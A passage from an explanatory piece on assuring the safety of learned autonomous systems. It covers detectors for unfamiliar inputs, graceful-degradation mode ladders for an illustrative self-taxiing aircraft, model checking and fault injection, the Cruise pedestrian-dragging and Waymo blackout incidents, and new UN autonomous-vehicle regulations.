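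Recent measurements support that decision. Rozumnyi and colleagues collected 655 pictures that people had wrongly assigned to one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, such as a picture of a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar pictures, every combination of network and detector wrongly accepted at least 51 per cent of these unfamiliar ones. Among networks trained specifically on ImageNet's categories, the best combination wrongly accepted 64 per cent.

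These pictures are harder than average because each had already fooled a person, and over half show something closely related to the category on the label. One leading network missed a share of them almost four times as high as on an earlier benchmark. But a tar seam that looks like a painted line also closely resembles something familiar, so these harder pictures may be the more relevant test for the taxiing aircraft.

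False alarms are just as serious. A detector that rejects 5 per cent of familiar pictures would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour at ten pictures a second. Designers could lower the threshold to avoid most of them, but the detector would then miss unfamiliar pictures even more often. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which uses a data set of 3.1 million images, found that existing detectors struggle when set to accept the usual 95 per cent of familiar pictures, and struggle more at 99 per cent. Many papers instead report the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar picture as stranger than a random familiar one. *ICONIC-444* warns that a detector can score over 90 per cent on this measure and still make many errors at the settings that safety requires.

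A more basic objection is that engineers have to test the detector on unfamiliar inputs, and any they can collect are no longer unforeseen. The choice of test pictures also greatly affects the measured error rate. The next table shows error rates from *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), at the standard 95 per cent setting, for detectors that work with a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten categories.

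| Detector | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Textures | Similar photographs of other things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 18% | 19% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenMax | 23% | 25% | 32% | 48% |
| ODIN | 24% | 69% | 68% | 77% |

ODIN does nearly as well as OpenMax on handwritten digits, but an approver who saw only those results would not know how badly it does on house numbers. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) addresses this problem for learned controllers by comparing detectors on nine kinds of injected anomaly. Testing on nine kinds is better than testing on one, but a detector may still perform differently on a kind that wasn't tested.

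The National Academies committee explains why no detector can be perfect. A network learns to represent only the aspects of its inputs that its training task requires. If every pale stripe in the training pictures was paint, training didn't require the taxiing network to represent the difference in texture between paint and shiny tar. The network may then represent the two identically, in which case a detector that uses its internal representation can't tell them apart. More varied training data helps, but nobody can guarantee that it varies in every way that will matter.

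Some unforeseen effects don't make the inputs look unusual. *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems* argues that detectors of unusual data are unsuited to finding changes in a system's behaviour that leave its data looking normal. For example, if the taxiing aircraft's steering becomes slightly weaker, every camera picture may still resemble the training pictures, even though the aircraft no longer responds to commands as it did in the tests.

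Cima and colleagues conclude that a detector needs the same kind of statistical analysis as the network it protects. One reasonable test is to leave whole conditions, such as snow or night, out of the detector's development and measure how many pictures from them it detects. The result applies to new conditions only if they are about as hard to recognise as the ones left out. If a detector missed 64 per cent of new kinds of event, and one occurred every 250 hours, an undetected one would occur about every 390 hours.

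That is too often for a detector alone to justify approval. The taxiing monitor is a better safeguard because it checks the aircraft's position and doesn't have to recognise tar or fog.

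## Whether the system degrades safely

When fog or fresh tar causes the network to make errors, the taxiing monitor brakes the aircraft to a stop. This protects people only if the aircraft stops somewhere safe.

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it is allowed to stop after a failure, and fail-operational if it must keep working. A passenger lift is fail-safe, while an airliner's flight controls are fail-operational. The taxiing aircraft can be either, depending on where it is. Suppose it loses its satellite signal on a runway, 200 metres from the next exit, and another aircraft will land in 60 seconds (illustrative figures, like all those for this aircraft). At 5 metres per second it clears the runway in 40 seconds. At half that speed it needs 80 seconds, so even slowing down, normally the cautious response, would leave it on the runway when the other aircraft lands.

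### A ladder of modes

Graceful degradation means that a system loses capability in safe steps. Designers define a mode for each step and specify what function the system still guarantees, what condition triggers the mode and how long it may last. The last step is a minimal-risk condition, a stable state that the system reaches when it can't continue its task.

| Mode | What the system guarantees | When the mode starts | Time limit |
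|---|---|---|---|
| Full function | Steers at up to 5 m/s, within 5 m of the centreline | All parts work and conditions are inside the operating domain | None |
| Reduced speed | Steers at up to 2.5 m/s, within the same 5 m | The monitor loses satellite positioning, or a detector reports unfamiliar pictures | 60 s |
| Handover | Keeps steering at up to 2.5 m/s while an alarm calls the pilot | Reduced speed reaches its time limit, or the operating domain is about to end | 10 s |
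| Stop | Brakes to a standstill, holds the brakes and alerts the tower | The pilot does not respond, the network fails, or the aircraft reaches the monitor's threshold | Until someone moves the aircraft |

The time limits matter because a system that has already lost one part is less able to survive losing another. If the monitor's remaining position source fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance of losing it is one in 2,000 over half an hour at reduced speed, but one in 60,000 over 60 seconds.

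Handover works only while the network can still steer, because the network has to steer until the pilot takes the controls. If the network has failed, the system skips this mode and brakes at once. The sequence of fallback modes also suits a taxiway better than a runway. On a runway in use, the aircraft should probably alert the tower immediately so that controllers can tell the landing aircraft to go around. If it can still steer, it should probably also keep its normal speed until the next exit.

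### Checking the ladder

Developers first have to show that each mode meets its own requirements. Normal service provides little evidence about the lower modes. If aircraft use the reduced-speed mode once in 100 hours of taxiing, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each taxi for 200 hours a year would use it 2,000 times a year. To meet the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the mode may fail dangerously in no more than one use in 100,000. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes 300,000 uses without a dangerous failure, which would take the fleet 150 years. Developers would have to trigger the mode deliberately in tests, and probably rely on analysis of its simpler parts as well.

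They then check that losing any part leads to a mode that doesn't need that part.

| Lost part | Next mode | What that mode relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | Reduced speed | The network, and a conventional vision program that checks it |
| Camera or network's computer | Stop | The monitor and the brakes |
| Monitor's computer | Stop | Brakes that engage by themselves when the computer's signal ceases |
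| Main brakes | Stop | A separate parking brake |

The safety analysis has to cover losses that occur together as well as single losses. At reduced speed, the network and the vision program share a camera, so losing it removes both the steering and the check on the steering. The aircraft must then be able to brake safely without knowing its position.

The third check is that every change of mode finishes in time from every state the system can reach. At full speed with an outward drift of 1 metre per second, the monitor has to start braking by the time the aircraft is 2.5 metres from the line. Suppose the monitor takes half a second to switch to another position source and can't brake during that time. An aircraft 2.4 metres from the line could be at 2.9 metres before the monitor responds, and would end up 5.4 metres away. The threshold therefore has to drop to 2 metres, or to 1.5 metres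 if two such switches can follow one another. Developers have to add up the delays along the slowest path to a standstill.

Finally, developers check that the system doesn't switch rapidly back and forth between modes, for example when the satellite signal cuts in and out beside a row of hangars. If each mode latches for the rest of the taxi run, the system can only switch to a more degraded mode, so it changes mode at most three times. A less strict latch could let it speed up again after 30 seconds of good signal.

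### Model checking and fault injection

A model checker is a program that explores every state a simplified model of the system can reach. A model of the taxiing ladder might have five modes (the four in the table and one for the pilot steering), six parts that either work or don't, and a timer that counts from 0 to 60 seconds. That model would have at most 5 × 2⁶ × 61 = 19,520 states, which a computer can examine in moments.

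Engineers give the tool properties to check, such as "after a handover starts, either the pilot is steering or the aircraft is standing still within 15 seconds". If a property can fail, the tool prints the sequence of events that leads to the failure. Suppose the designers wrote a rule that cancels a handover when the satellite signal returns and restarts the 60 seconds at reduced speed. If the signal flickered, the system could repeat this cycle indefinitely without handing control to the pilot or stopping the aircraft. Each rule looks sensible by itself, and testers would find the fault only if the signal came and went at the right moments.

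The result applies to the model, which may assume that a failed part goes silent. A real camera can freeze and keep sending its last picture, so the network keeps reporting the same distance and everything looks normal. Zheng and colleagues propose that learned components should report an "unknown" or degraded status when an input is missing or too uncertain, so that later parts can respond in an orderly way. This would help with a dead camera, but the system would still need a way to detect a frozen one.

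Engineers use fault injection on the real system to find such problems. They unplug the camera, freeze its picture, delay its data, or cut the power to a computer halfway through a mode change, then record which mode starts and how soon. If each of the six parts can fail in four ways, there are 24 single faults and 240 pairs of faults in different parts. Trying all 264 in each of the three modes in which the system steers takes 792 tests, which is feasible.

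The timing of faults is harder to cover by testing. If a fault does harm only when it occurs during a particular 20 milliseconds of each second, a test that injects it at a random moment has a 2 per cent chance of hitting that window, and testers need about 150 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of hitting it at least once. An approver needs both model checking, which covers every order of events that the model includes, and fault injection, which shows whether the real parts fail, and respond to failure, in the way the model assumes.

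### Weakening a specification when its assumptions fail

A verified ladder also depends on assumptions about the outside world. Some tools generate a controller from a specification that consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees about the system. If an assumption proves false in service, the controller no longer has to meet the guarantees and may do anything. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) describes a way to repair such a specification automatically while giving up as little as possible.

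One of its examples is a coal mine pump that must run when the water is high and must be off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two guarantees contradict each other. Deleting either guarantee restores consistency, but the resulting controller either runs the pump all the time or never runs it. A better repair weakens the first guarantee to "run the pump when the water is high and there is no methane".

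The taxiing aircraft could face a similar conflict between "leave the runway if another aircraft is landing" and "do not move without a position source". The equivalent fix would apply the first rule only when a position source works.

The method has four steps.

1. It takes a record of what happened and finds the assumptions that the record breaks.
2. It weakens each broken assumption enough to allow the record. It can restrict when a rule applies, add another acceptable outcome, or replace "always" with "eventually".
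3. It checks whether any controller can still meet all the guarantees. If none can, a tool works out how the environment could force a violation, and the method weakens the guarantees to allow for that behaviour. It repeats this until some controller can meet them.
4. It keeps the versions with the strongest guarantees. If two versions keep different guarantees and neither is stronger, a person has to choose.

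The original specification for a device that shares out access to a data connection assumed that nobody would ever lock the connection. After a lock, the method could replace this assumption with the assumption that the connection always eventually becomes available again, which was enough to keep every guarantee.

Georgescu and colleagues compared the method with deleting rules on five small systems: the shared connection, the pump, a lift and two versions of a traffic controller. The method gave the better specification each time, by their own criteria. In three of the five, deletion lost guarantees that the method kept. In the other two, both kept all the guarantees, but the method retained more of the original assumptions.

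An approver might prefer weaker assumptions, because a specification that offers the same guarantees under weaker assumptions offers them in more situations. Georgescu and colleagues prefer stronger assumptions because very weak ones can force later repairs to give up guarantees unnecessarily. Their final pump specification reportedly keeps both original guarantees, but in some cases where high water and methane coincide, meeting both would require the pump to be on and off at once. The new assumptions must therefore still exclude those cases, and someone who knows the mine would have to confirm that those cases can't happen.

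The search is also slow. For the pump, it went through 4,571 candidate specifications to arrive at one. Georgescu and colleagues recommend the method for situations without a hard time limit, which rules out using it to choose a mode while an aircraft is moving. Engineers could use it on the ground after an incident to work out how the ladder should change.

### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

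On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from the investigators' reports.

| Time after the taxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The taxi, travelling at 18.6 mph, wrongly classifies the collision as a side impact |
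| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and find it already moving |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Cruise explained that the taxi pulled over instead of making an emergency stop because the system had classified the collision as a side impact. An error in the map contributed, since the taxi was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move. The investigators identified no hardware or software failure. The system performed a manoeuvre that its designers intended for other circumstances, so it would have passed a test that checked only whether the taxi could pull over.

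The taxi had already stopped, and its move towards a supposedly safer state made her injuries worse. Koopman points out that "minimal risk condition", as the industry standard SAE J3016 uses it, means only a stable stopped condition and doesn't guarantee the lowest risk. Koopman also suggests that public criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged the designers to get vehicles out of the lane quickly.

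After a collision, a needless emergency stop blocks a lane, but a mistaken pull-over can kill someone. The vehicle should therefore stay still by default until there is good evidence that nobody is under it, and that evidence shouldn't come only from the perception system that has just lost track of a person. Koopman recommends at least a brief wait for remote staff. The taxi did have one useful safeguard, a wheel-slip check, without which it might have continued for up to 100 feet. But the check triggered a gradual stop, which took another three seconds.

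No one could have found the problem from Cruise's driving record. A report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, describes the accident as the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise vehicle in over five million miles. In those miles, presumably no vehicle had to decide what to do with a person underneath it.

### A fleet that stopped together

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But from about 5 p.m., requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some taxis waited at junctions. Waymo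 suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the vehicle drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, staff or emergency crews had to retrieve it. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a page from the county transport authority (SFCTA), says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure seems to be the number of stops, not vehicles.

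In January, a Waymo representative told the regulator that stalled vehicles had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFCTA counts at least three. The stalled taxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the electrical substation where the power cut began.

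Waiting for confirmation is a cautious choice for one taxi, but the taxis shared a limited number of staff. Suppose 800 taxis rely on 20 people who each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 requests a minute. If each taxi sends one request an hour on a normal day, the staff receive about 13 a minute. If each moving taxi sends one every ten minutes in a blackout, the full fleet would send 80 a minute. A queue would grow until 400 taxis were waiting, each for about ten minutes at a time, and the 400 still moving were sending 40 requests a minute. If the same blackout affected only 300 taxis, they would send 30 requests a minute and hardly have to wait. This may explain why the confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages, as Waymo said it had.

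A power cut can also disable several fallbacks at once. The outage affected Waymo's own facilities that afternoon, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that it knocked out mobile networks, which remote help depends on. The article warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake or flood. An analysis published by Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, a problem remote staff may struggle to solve if they handle each vehicle separately.

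Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that vehicles there need less confirmation. These changes address the cause of this queue but may not prevent queues with other causes. According to SFCTA, company representatives declined to say at a city hearing in March how many remote operators Waymo has for each vehicle. An approver would need that figure to estimate when a queue would form.

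A fleet therefore needs its own ladder, with an entry condition such as "more than 50 vehicles are waiting for help" and a planned response such as sending no more vehicles into the area. The same applies at an airport. If interference with satellite signals stopped every taxiing aircraft at once, the aircraft could block the route fire engines need, even though each had reached its minimal-risk condition.

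### Handing control to a person

Remote staff connected to the Cruise taxi within five seconds, but it had started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. A person on board may also be too slow. In a driving simulator study published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take back control from an automated car on a motorway when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.5 seconds when they had nothing else to do and 6 seconds when they were reading.

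A ten-second limit would have been too short for the slowest drivers. Drivers usually react faster in an emergency, but they may take hold of the wheel before they understand the situation. Pilots might do better or worse while taxiing, so the developers would have to measure pilots' response times, including when they are busy with a checklist. Handover can reduce how often the system has to stop, but some pilots will miss the limit whatever the results, so the aircraft still needs a safe mode that stops it without them.

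Existing rules for cars take the same approach. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway. It requires the car to keep driving while it signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brakes to a standstill, normally starting at least ten seconds after the signal and braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. In a severe failure, it may start braking at once.

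At 130 kilometres per hour, the highest speed the regulation now allows, the car travels about 360 metres in those ten seconds and another 160 metres while braking. The system must therefore keep steering for 19 seconds and over half a kilometre, possibly after one of its parts has failed, so even a system that is allowed to stop must be fail-operational for that long.

### The UN regulation of 2026

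A driverless vehicle has nobody on board to take over, so its own fallback has to be enough. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for such vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and present a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185, covering cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. The final amendments in June changed the regulation's fallback requirements, among other things.

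A safety case would let an approver ask a manufacturer what the vehicle checks after a collision before it moves again, and how many vehicles can need help at once before the queue becomes unmanageable. Much will depend on whether approvers ask. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, called the new rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

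The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) gave formal notice of it on 30 July, and it will apply in countries that are party to the underlying treaty and don't opt out. The treaty gives them six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

The United States is not a party to that treaty, so the regulation will not govern Waymo's service in San Francisco. The forum also adopted a parallel text under a second treaty, which the United States has joined. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* summarises its requirements as a safety case, tests (in simulation, on tracks and on real roads), and monitoring after vehicles enter service. Countries in the second treaty have to consider such a text for their own law but don't have to adopt it.
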